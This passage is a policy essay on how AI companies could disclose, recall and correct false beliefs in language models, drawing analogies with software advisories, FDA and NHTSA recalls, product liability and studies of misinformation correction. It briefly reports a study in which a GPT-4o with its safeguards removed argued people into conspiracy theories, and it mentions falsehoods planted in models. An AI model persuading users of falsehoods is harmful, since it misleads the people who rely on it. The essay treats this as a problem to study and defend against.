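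The company can often publish a warning without revealing the method. Project Zero began a trial of something similar in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces which company received the report, which product is affected and when the 90 days end, but withholds technical details that would help an attacker (Willis, 2025). For a planted telephone number, the company could publish the false number and the correct one while it investigates how the false one got in. FLARE-AI's form would help identify such cases because it includes a question at the start about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

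A single deadline also fits false beliefs poorly, because the company can add a line to the system prompt within hours but may need months to train a new model. The finder could set a short deadline for correcting the answer and a longer one for explaining what the company will do about the model's weights. CISA's guide allows a temporary measure to count as a response. Deadlines can also usefully press companies to act, and Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches.

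Publishing the finding makes later tests harder to interpret, as happened with bixonimania, because chatbots can then find the truth by searching the web. Before publishing, the finder should record how often each version gives the false answer, with web search on and off. Once a company has changed its chatbot, the finder can no longer test the old version.

### An advisory for a false belief

CISA's guide defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, so most false beliefs would probably not qualify for a CVE identifier. A database of AI flaws could issue its own identifiers. These would be useful because people may describe the same falsehood in many ways, and app developers need to know whether two reports concern the same problem.

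The list of affected versions would also need to change, because a version of a program either contains a faulty line of code or doesn't, whereas one version of a language model may give the false answer in 80% of conversations and another in 5%. The rate may also depend on the language, the system prompt and whether search is on. An advisory should therefore state the false claim, the correct information, and how often each version gave the false answer under which conditions. It should include some of the test questions so that app developers can check their own products, but leave out others for use in later tests.

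CISA advises companies against silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Customers are much less likely to install a patch if they don't know why they need it. This matters less for a chatbot on the company's own servers, where a correction reaches every user of that version automatically. But customers on older snapshots and people with downloaded copies can't act on a fix they don't know about.

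An advisory could also alert other companies whose models may repeat the same falsehood. In software, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can inform several companies privately and help them agree on a publication date. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors or publish them. The finder therefore has to contact each company separately, using forms that differ greatly in length. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields, and MITRE ATLAS's has 53.

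FLARE-AI can send the same report to every affected developer. Each company would still have to test its own models, because one model may have learned the falsehood in training while another finds it through web search. A shared advisory could give the claim one identifier and list each company's results and fixes separately. Competition may discourage companies from cooperating, as O'Brien and colleagues note, and they may need outside incentives to do so. But warning a competitor about a fake disease should be easier than sharing details of an attack, because the warning reveals little about how either company's model works.

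### How long old versions stay in use

A published fix protects only the people who install it. The telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches examined how some 13,000 organisations patched flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). They had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full patch had risen from 32 days to 43. The security company Qualys contributed an analysis of more than a billion patching records to the study (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Qualys has a commercial interest in the problem, but the figures suggest that even a public warning about active attacks doesn't get most organisations to finish patching quickly.

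These percentages don't apply directly to language models, because a company can correct a hosted model for everyone at once. The delays arise with versions that someone else has to update.

| Version in use | Who has to act | What the original company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot on the company's servers | The customer, unless the company changes or retires the snapshot | Write to the customers who use it and set an end date |
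| Downloaded open weights | Whoever holds the copy | Publish corrected weights and an advisory |
| Fine-tuned descendant | The developer who made it | Publish corrected weights, training documents and tests |
| Model trained on the faulty model's answers | The developer of that model | Publish the false claim, the correct information and tests |

Snapshots are the easiest of these to deal with, because the company can see from its own records who still uses them. Changing a snapshot without asking customers would defeat its purpose, and correcting one fact might break a program that expects answers in a certain form. The company could offer a corrected snapshot alongside the old one and give customers a deadline for switching. If the falsehood is dangerous, it could retire the old snapshot immediately, provided its contracts allow that.

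When a model's weights are open, the company may not know who has a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable for them. Withdrawn text can also persist in copies of training data that people have already downloaded. Dolma, the collection used to train OLMo, contains at least 91 retracted papers.

Fine-tuned versions of a model add another delay. Willis calls the equivalent delay in software the "upstream patch gap". A chipmaker may repair its driver, the program that lets other software use the chip, but phones remain vulnerable until the phone maker includes the new driver in an update and the owner installs it. With a language model, the original developer might publish a correction within a week, but a hospital supplier that had fine-tuned the original model would then have to repeat its training and testing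 before hospitals received the correction.

The supplier might prefer to apply the fix to the model it already has. A small add-on to the weights, like the 731-kilobyte file in the experiment on invented packages, would be easy to distribute. But the original company calculated the add-on for weights that fine-tuning has since changed, so the add-on may work less well or cause new side effects. Repeating the fine-tuning on corrected weights is safer, although that training could bring the falsehood back. Either way, the supplier needs the original company's test questions as well as its patch.

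The patch won't work on a model trained on the faulty model's answers, because that model has different weights. Its developer may not know that some of the training text came from the faulty model. An advisory could still help, because the developer could search the training data for the false claim and run the published tests. Longpre and colleagues' list of future work on FLARE-AI includes flaws that spread through fine-tuning, APIs and shared training data.

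## What do product recalls offer?

In a product recall, the seller has to find out who has the faulty product, notify them, and report to a regulator how many products it has repaired, whereas software vendors publish a fix and mostly leave customers to install it. A company correcting a language model could copy most of the recall steps. But repair counts mainly show whether a remedy reached people, and regulators have twice questioned whether a car software update that reached nearly every vehicle had worked.

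### From classification to closure

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* sets out the procedure for recalling medical devices. Manufacturers start almost all of these recalls voluntarily, and the agency rarely orders one. A recall can mean taking a device away or correcting it where it is, for example by repairing or relabelling it. This is broader than the definition in the EU's AI Act, which leaves out repair.

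A device recall usually runs like this:

1. **Assess the hazard.** The FDA considers whether the product has already injured anyone, who is exposed to it, and how likely and how serious further harm would be. It pays particular attention to people at greatest risk, such as children or surgical patients.
2. **Classify the recall.** In Class I, there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. In Class II, the harm may be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In Class III, harm to health is unlikely.
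3. **Set the scope.** The firm decides whether the recall stops at wholesalers, extends to shops or goes all the way to users.
4. **Notify customers.** A letter identifies the product, explains the hazard, tells recipients what to do and gives them an easy way to reply. The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent cases in which other measures seem inadequate.
5. **Repair or remove the product.** Customers follow the instructions and pass the notice on to their own customers where necessary.
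6. **Check effectiveness.** The firm contacts some or all of the customers it notified.
7. **Report and close.** The firm sends the FDA progress reports, usually every two to four weeks, and the FDA decides when the recall is over.

The recall plan specifies one of five levels of effectiveness check:

| Level | Share of notified customers that the firm contacts |
|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, decided case by case |
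| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | None |

In an effectiveness check, the recalling firm finds out whether customers received the notice and acted on it, but not whether the repaired device works. The FDA is meant to consider that too when it decides whether to close the recall, because it must first be assured that the product no longer breaks the law or endangers health.

When manufacturers start a correction to reduce a risk to health, they must report it within 10 working days. They must also keep a record of corrections too minor to report. A similar rule for language models would create a record of corrections that companies now make without telling anyone.

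Another useful recall rule requires car manufacturers in the US to write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect, even if they have no repair to offer, and to write again when the repair is ready. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, describes the rule in its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). For some defects, owners also receive advice not to drive the car or to park it away from buildings. A company with a faulty model could likewise tell health apps to stop using it for questions about medicines, then write again once it has a correction.

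### How many products get repaired

The average completion rate for vehicle recalls that began in 2024 was 73.4%, according to NHTSA. Over the previous ten years, the yearly average ranged from 61.5% to 73.0%. These figures cover recalls with at least five quarters of reports and any that reached 100% sooner.

NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a weighted average completion rate of 65.8% for recalls from 2012 to 2022. The car's age makes the biggest difference. Owners of cars up to three years old complete about 87% of repairs, partly because they still take their cars to the manufacturer's dealers for servicing. Older cars change hands more often and go back to those dealers less.

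Many owners may never see the recall notice. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its letters. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address each year. Canvassers who went door to door in a pilot project found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

More owners get a recalled product repaired when the repair is easier. In the recall of Takata airbags, the largest in US history, repairs doubled in some cases after dealers received better incentives and offered mobile repairs and free towing. NHTSA also found that repeated contact through several channels worked much better than one letter.

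The rates for other consumer products are lower. At a workshop in 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that firms had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Shops can return unsold stock, but a manufacturer seldom knows who bought a toaster or a toy. The 6% understates how many people are safe, because someone who throws a cheap toy away without telling the manufacturer counts as not responding.

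Vehicle recalls reach higher completion rates than recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment, mainly because states register vehicle owners, according to NHTSA. A company that hosts a language model has even better records, since it knows which customers use which version. Once people download the weights, the company is closer to a toaster manufacturer, which has no register of owners.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

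A software update avoids most of these difficulties because the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer. Tesla used one in December 2023 to correct Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, called Autosteer, and the driver has to supervise it constantly.

NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021 and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it in ways Tesla could have foreseen. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency began a series of meetings with Tesla about its concerns on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

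Justia's *TESLA MODEL S 2013*, a summary of the recall, describes the remedy as a free over-the-air update and gives 10 February 2024 as the date of the letters to owners. According to Teslarati, the update was meant to keep drivers attentive by adding checks when they used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic controls, and it could eventually suspend a driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

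The recall was very successful by the usual measure, the share of cars remedied. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars, or about 90%, by the end of March 2024, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025.

The regulator had begun to doubt the remedy well before then. According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, it closed the original investigation on 25 April 2024, having found Autopilot's controls and warnings insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. At the same time, it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect.

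NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the document that opened the query, lists 20 crashes and several reasons for concern. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had raised doubts. Owners had to switch on part of the remedy, and drivers could easily switch it off. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them.

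*NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. This test is stronger evidence than the crashes because it compares the same behaviour before and after the fix, but it concerns only one part of the remedy. Twenty crashes among some two million cars prove little unless we know how many happened over the same distance before the update.

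In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed information on how it had developed the fix and used human behaviour to test it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest possible remedy. That was a critic's view, and NHTSA had not reached the same conclusion. The agency does not appear to have published a decision since, so the query seems to be still open as of December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

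The 98.8% figure measures whether Tesla delivered the software, not whether owners switched on the optional part, warnings came earlier or drivers paid more attention. A company that corrects a language model could likewise mistake delivery for success by reporting that all its servers run the new version without checking the model's answers about bixonimania.

### Fixes that reach every car

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem, sometimes passing stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing or whose stop arms were out. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, and it filed the recall on 10 December.

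Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

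The timing of the incidents does not prove that the update failed. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, only weeks before Waymo finished the update, so most of the time people spent watching for such incidents came after it. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. Still, if the update had fixed the problem, there should have been few new incidents.

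NHTSA had better evidence when it closed a different Tesla inquiry in July 2026. Owners of some Model 3 and Model Y cars had complained of unexpected braking, and Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. According to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports of the problem fell from 300 when the inquiry opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the inquiry, which covered 695,000 cars, because there was little evidence of danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

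Here the regulator could look at the fault as well as the number of updated cars. Complaints are an imperfect measure of a fault, since owners may stop reporting a problem they have got used to. They are a worse measure of a false belief in an AI model, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, whereas a driver notices when a car brakes for no reason.

### Applying the steps to a model

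A company could adapt the FDA's classes to false beliefs about health. A wrong maximum dose for a children's medicine would be Class I. Bixonimania would probably be Class II, because a person with sore eyelids might put off treatment for a real but curable condition. "Vegetative electron microscopy" would be Class III. The classes cover only harm to health, so the company would need a separate scale for false beliefs that damage people's reputations or finances, such as a false accusation of murder.

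The classes describe the danger to someone who is exposed, not how many people are. To decide how urgently to act, a company could estimate the number of people harmed:

people harmed = people who ask × share who get the falsehood × share who act on it × share of those who come to harm

Suppose 100,000 people a month ask about a medicine, 20% of them get the false answer, 5% of those act on it, and 1% of those who act suffer serious harm. The falsehood then seriously harms 10 people a month. The company can estimate the first two numbers from its records and tests, but will have to guess the other two. If it waits for reliable figures on harm, people may be hurt in the meantime.

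Affected units are harder to count for AI models than for cars, which each have an identification number. "One model" could mean one set of weights, a thousand apps that use it or a million conversations. The most practical unit for a recall is probably a deployment, because someone is responsible for each one and can correct it. A deployment is one version of the model in one product, with its own system prompt and search settings. Repairing it does nothing for the people who have already heard the falsehood.

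A completion rate based on deployments can still be misleading. If 500 business customers use a faulty snapshot and 450 of them switch to the corrected one, the completion rate is 90%. But if the remaining 50 send 40% of the questions, the faulty version still receives that 40%. The company should report both figures.

| Recall step | Equivalent for a language model | Where the comparison fails |
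|---|---|---|
| Identify the product | List every version, app and snapshot that gives the false answer | One version may give it only some of the time |
| Set the scope | Decide whether to contact only direct customers or also their users | The company may not know who uses a customer's app |
| Notify | Send the false claim, the correct information and instructions | Nobody may be able to trace downloaded copies |
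| Remedy | Correct the prompt, sources or weights | A correction may work for one wording and fail for another |
| Effectiveness check | Ask customers whether they have switched and run the test questions | Their own prompts may bring the falsehood back |
| Close | Confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable | No authority has this job for ordinary false answers |

For 500 customers, a Level C check would mean contacting 50 of them and a Level D check only 10. A company that can see from its own servers which version each customer uses has little reason to check so few. It could check all 500 automatically and phone only those whose products affect people's health. It would still have to ask customers about anything it can't see, such as an old copy of the false answer stored in an app.

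The company should keep copies it can't trace in its report, because leaving them out would make the completion rate look better than it is. NHTSA's quarterly form has separate columns for products that a manufacturer couldn't reach and for those that were scrapped, stolen or exported. A developer that releases open weights could similarly publish the number of downloads of the faulty version and state that it doesn't know how many copies are still in use.

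Someone other than the team that made the correction should close the recall. A medical device firm can ask to close a recall, but the FDA decides. Without such an authority, an AI company could give the decision to its safety staff or an outside tester and publish the conditions for closure in advance. If the false belief comes back, the company should also be able to reopen the case, as NHTSA can with a recall query.

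### Who can order a recall of a model?

In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the recall or withdrawal of a general-purpose AI model. However, the Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal refer to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. A general-purpose model is a component inside many such products, and the Act doesn't explain what recalling one would involve once other companies have built it into theirs.

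The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and discuss remedies with the provider before requesting a measure. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require general-purpose models to give true answers, which is another reason one false belief would rarely justify such a measure.

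The United States has no equivalent recall power over general-purpose models. The FDA's rules could apply if a company sold a medical device that used a language model, but not every chatbot that answers health questions counts as a device. For most false beliefs, legal pressure to repair the model would have to come from lawsuits.

### Is a false answer a defective product?

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and Recital 13 treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not settle whether software counts as a product. A large enough change to an old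 model could make it legally a new product, though correcting one fact probably wouldn't.

The same recital excludes information, which "is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives the contents of media files and e-books as examples. A chatbot is software whose main output is information, so the recital supports arguments both for and against treating it as a product. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but do not create rules.

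In the leading European case, *VI v Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2021 that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. The Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* had published a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone. The court held that the advice was a service, that the printed paper was only its medium, and that the advice was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics.

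The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result 30 years earlier in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, picked and ate wild mushrooms, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. It worried that liability without fault would discourage people from publishing ideas. It also held that a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

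On this reasoning, a chatbot that calls a poisonous mushroom edible does what the encyclopedia did, and its answer is information regardless of what software produced it. The comparison is strongest when someone asks a general question and the chatbot's reply reads like a page from a reference book.

But *Winter* also contains the best argument against treating chatbots this way. Earlier courts had held makers of aeronautical charts liable as manufacturers when chart errors contributed to plane crashes. The Ninth Circuit accepted those decisions because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. An app sold to identify mushrooms from photographs looks much more like a compass than an encyclopedia does.

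*Krone* is also compatible with this argument. A newspaper without its health column is still a newspaper, but a chatbot without its answers has no function, so the accuracy of those answers could be an inherent characteristic of the product. The new directive even covers some digital services that supply information, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If wrong traffic data can make a navigation system defective, wrong dosage information could presumably make a medical chatbot defective.

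This argument seems stronger for specialised tools than for general chatbots, since a buyer can reasonably expect a dosage calculator to get doses right. No court has settled the question under the new directive, because the products it covers are not yet on the market.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the distinction between the app's defects and its content.

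Someone harmed by a false belief would have to fit their legal claim into that distinction. "The chatbot told me this mushroom was safe" sounds like a complaint about expression, while "The company trained the chatbot to guess confidently and left web search off for questions about poisoning" sounds like one about design. A judge might decide that the design complaint only rewords the first, but it would be more convincing if records showed that the company knew about the falsehood and had a working correction.

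False statements about people usually lead to defamation claims instead. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The new EU directive would not have helped Walters either, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation. This is one reason complaints like noyb's rely on data protection law.

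Product liability could also affect whether a company announces a recall. Under the new directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall of it, though a recall alone does not create a presumption of a defect. A company might therefore prefer to correct a model quietly. But the directive also makes manufacturers liable for failing to supply software updates needed for safety, if they control the updates. It lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. If the directive covers false answers, a company that found a dangerous falsehood and didn't correct it could have to disclose its test results to a person harmed by it.

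## Should users who heard the falsehood be told?

Correcting a model changes only its later answers. Someone told by a chatbot in March that they had bixonimania may still believe it in June, long after the fix, and has no reason to ask again. So if a falsehood could hurt someone, the company should also tell the people who received it. Research on corrections suggests that this would help, though it often wouldn't remove the false belief completely. No AI company is publicly known to have told users that a specific answer they received was false.

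### Who could receive a notice

A company can notify exactly the users whose stored conversations contain the claim, but only while those conversations exist. Users delete chats, some products offer temporary ones, and companies delete old records on a schedule, so the records could be gone before a three-month investigation ends. As soon as the company confirms the falsehood, it should search for the claim and save a list of the affected accounts and dates. It doesn't need to keep the conversations themselves any longer than usual.

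A search for "bixonimania" also finds chats that call it a hoax, so a second model would have to sort the matches. Staff could check its judgements on a small sample with names removed.

The company often can't do any of this for products that other businesses build on its model. The developer of a health app, for example, knows who its users are and may hold the only lasting copy of their conversations. Under some contracts, the company can't store conversations at all. It can send the developer the false claim, the affected versions and dates, search terms and a draft notice, but it has to rely on the developer to use them.

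| Who gets the notice | What the company needs | Who still won't hear |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose conversations contain the claim | Stored conversations, a reliable search and a way to contact each account | People who deleted the chat, used no account or heard the claim from someone else |
| All users | A message in the app or an email | Former users and people who use the model through other companies' products |
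| Application developers | A list of customers by model version, and their cooperation | Users of apps whose developers keep no logs or do nothing |
| The public | A web page and press coverage | Anyone who doesn't see either |

### The continued influence effect

People often keep relying on information after learning that it was false, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 74 students in Sydney read 12 pairs of short news reports. The first report in each pair gave a cause for an event, such as someone lighting a bushfire on purpose. For half of the pairs, the second report didn't mention the cause again. For a quarter, it gave a different cause, such as lightning. For the other quarter, it gave the new cause and also reminded readers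 that authorities had ruled out the old one.

The students then answered questions such as whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more reliance on the first cause, they averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with the new cause alone and 0.49 with both the new cause and the reminder. The reminder also helped them remember that the story had changed. They mentioned the change 53% of the time with the reminder and 32% without it. No group read about the events without the false cause, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.49 came from the falsehood.

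*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate how much a falsehood still influences people after it is corrected. The average effect was small and only just statistically significant, a correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean no remaining influence. But corrections worked less well if the falsehood had come from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if time had passed before the correction. All three could apply to someone who trusts a chatbot, asks it repeatedly and gets a notice weeks later.

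Laboratory results may also be too optimistic. In Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of 65 attempts to correct misinformation, the correlation between receiving a correction and believing the falsehood less was 0.48 when researchers had made up the misinformation for the experiment, but 0.14 when it came from the real world.

Researchers disagree about how to describe such partial success. A much-cited meta-analysis called attempts to debunk scientific misinformation "on average, not successful", with an overall effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this figure combined how far corrections reduced a false belief with how much of the belief remained.

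Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing. When the two effects are analysed separately, corrections reduced belief in the falsehood by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39. Simmons adds that the studies differ too much for either average to be reliable.

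Chan and Albarracín (2025), who conducted the meta-analysis, argue in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that debunking a claim means defeating it, not just weakening it. They also found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections fail. The dispute matters little to a company deciding whether to send a notice, because both sides accept that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them.

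### What makes a correction stronger

One explanation for the effect is that people build a mental picture of an event and don't like to leave a gap in it. Someone told that the chemical company didn't poison the fish may still want to know what did. A replacement explanation weakens the effect, though it often doesn't eliminate it (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026, *The continued influence effect and situation models*). Someone who thinks bixonimania is making their eyelids sore therefore needs to hear what else could be causing the soreness.

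Hey and colleagues' own experiment tested whether a retraction works better when its source is more credible. They had 435 people read a news story about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. Either a respected journalist or a less credible blogger retracted the claim that a company had dumped chemicals. The journalist's retraction worked better, but only if readers knew who it came from before they read it. A notice should therefore start by naming its sender and any independent expert who supports it.

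Corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis, found that false beliefs persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons for them. Someone who has connected the diagnosis with late nights at a computer has come up with such a reason, so just telling them that the disease doesn't exist may not be enough.

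### Corrections to a chatbot's own answers

Two studies from 2026 tested corrections of things a chatbot had said. For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. Belief in the claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three sources of correction. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups.

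The finding that all three corrections worked equally well is weaker than it sounds. The published statistics cover about 102 people, or 34 per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group that received no correction.

Keeping users' trust is good for the company but not necessarily for users, who may go on to believe the next false answer. Some participants took Drew's correction as a sign that it learns from its mistakes. A company that has only added a line to the system prompt shouldn't give that impression.

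In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o and had people discuss with it a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

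This is the best evidence that people will give up a falsehood they got from a chatbot. But the correction came within minutes, took a whole conversation, and came from researchers whose views were obvious. Neither study tested a short notice sent weeks later, and apparently no other published experiment has.

A conversation may also work better than a written notice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested chatbots in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. People who discussed their conspiracy beliefs with a chatbot gave them up more often than people who read a fact sheet or chatted about something else. A notice could therefore link to a conversation about the correction, once the company has checked that the model now gets the answer right.

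### Facebook's COVID-19 notices

Facebook has notified exposed users on a large scale. Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020) reports that in April 2020 it decided to contact people who had liked, commented on or reacted to debunked posts about the coronavirus, but not people who had only read them. VentureBeat's *Facebook to alert users exposed to coronavirus misinformation* reports that the messages linked to the World Health Organization's list of myths but didn't identify the false post. Someone who had liked several posts about the virus therefore couldn't tell from the message which one was wrong.

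In December 2020, Facebook switched from messages in the news feed to direct notifications, which were meant to be more specific, according to Business Standard's *Facebook to notify users who like, share Covid-19-related misinformation*. Facebook is not known to have published data on whether either version changed what people believed.

The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with a simulated news feed, reported in George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* (2022). People judged stories more accurately when the feed included fact-checks, even though they were free to ignore them. But these corrections appeared in the same feed as the false stories, whereas Facebook's notices came afterwards.

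A correction notice might also lead users to assume that the company has checked everything else its chatbot told them. Social Media Today quotes research in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning.

In May 2021, Facebook stopped removing posts that said the virus was man-made, citing new investigations into its origin, according to an update to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020). A correction about bixonimania carries no risk of being reversed in this way, since its inventor has explained the hoax. When a scientific claim is disputed, the AI company should say how certain it is and be ready to revise its correction.

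### Safety letters to doctors

Drug companies and regulators write to doctors when they discover a new risk in a medicine. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* (Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues, 2018) says that such letters can change what doctors prescribe. But *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, a German study of letters about a group of antibiotics, notes that three systematic reviews had covered many studies with contradictory results. A chatbot company can't assume that its users will act on a warning if trained professionals don't reliably do so.

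Timing may be part of the problem. A doctor may read a letter about a drug in March and not consider prescribing it until June. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, a study of Irish doctors and pharmacists, suggests putting the warning in the patient's electronic record, where the doctor will see it when considering the drug. It also recommends making clear who is responsible for acting on a letter. A model's developer and its business customers could assign that responsibility in their contracts.

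A chatbot that can refer to past conversations could also begin by correcting its earlier answer when someone who received the false diagnosis mentions their eyes again. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood supports this. But it would reach only people who return to the subject, so it should supplement a notice.

*Improving patient safety through medicine risk communication* reports that even in medicine, nobody routinely checks whether risk messages work. A chatbot company would find this harder to check, because it has no equivalent of prescription records to show what people did after reading the notice. It could at least ask a sample of recipients what they now believe, and compare their answers with those of people who haven't yet received the notice.

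### The case against telling people

If users get notices about every mistake, they'll stop reading them. Nobody appears to have measured how soon this would happen with chatbots, but the company can limit the risk by writing only to people who received the falsehood, and only when it could damage someone's health, finances or reputation. It can list smaller errors on a public page, as software companies do with advisories. An error that is trivial for most people may still matter to a few. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't justify a message to every user, but a scientist whose draft paper contains it because of a chatbot would want to know before submitting the paper.

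Experiments have mostly found that a correction does not spread the falsehood by repeating it, though some people worry that it will. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), which reports three experiments with 1,718 people, using false claims that few of them would have heard before. A week later, people who had seen only the correction did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen nothing. Prike, Blackley and colleagues got similar results in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), except for some mixed evidence that a correction can backfire when readers have reason to distrust it. A company that has just admitted to misinforming people may well face that distrust, which is another reason to link to an independent source.

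False accusations against private people need more care. Telling all users that Arve Hjalmar Holmen did not murder his sons would link his name to a murder for millions of people who had never heard of him. The company should contact only the people who received the accusation, and ask him first.

Privacy is a harder objection, because finding the people who heard the falsehood means searching conversations they thought were private. Companies already run automatic classifiers on users' messages, and a search for one known falsehood reveals less than many of those do. Still, users may not expect the search, and in Europe the company would need a legal basis for it. The company should explain the practice in its privacy policy. The notice could also reveal what someone asked, for example if a partner sees an email about a question on sexual health. A message with a neutral title that opens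 only after the user signs in would reduce that risk.

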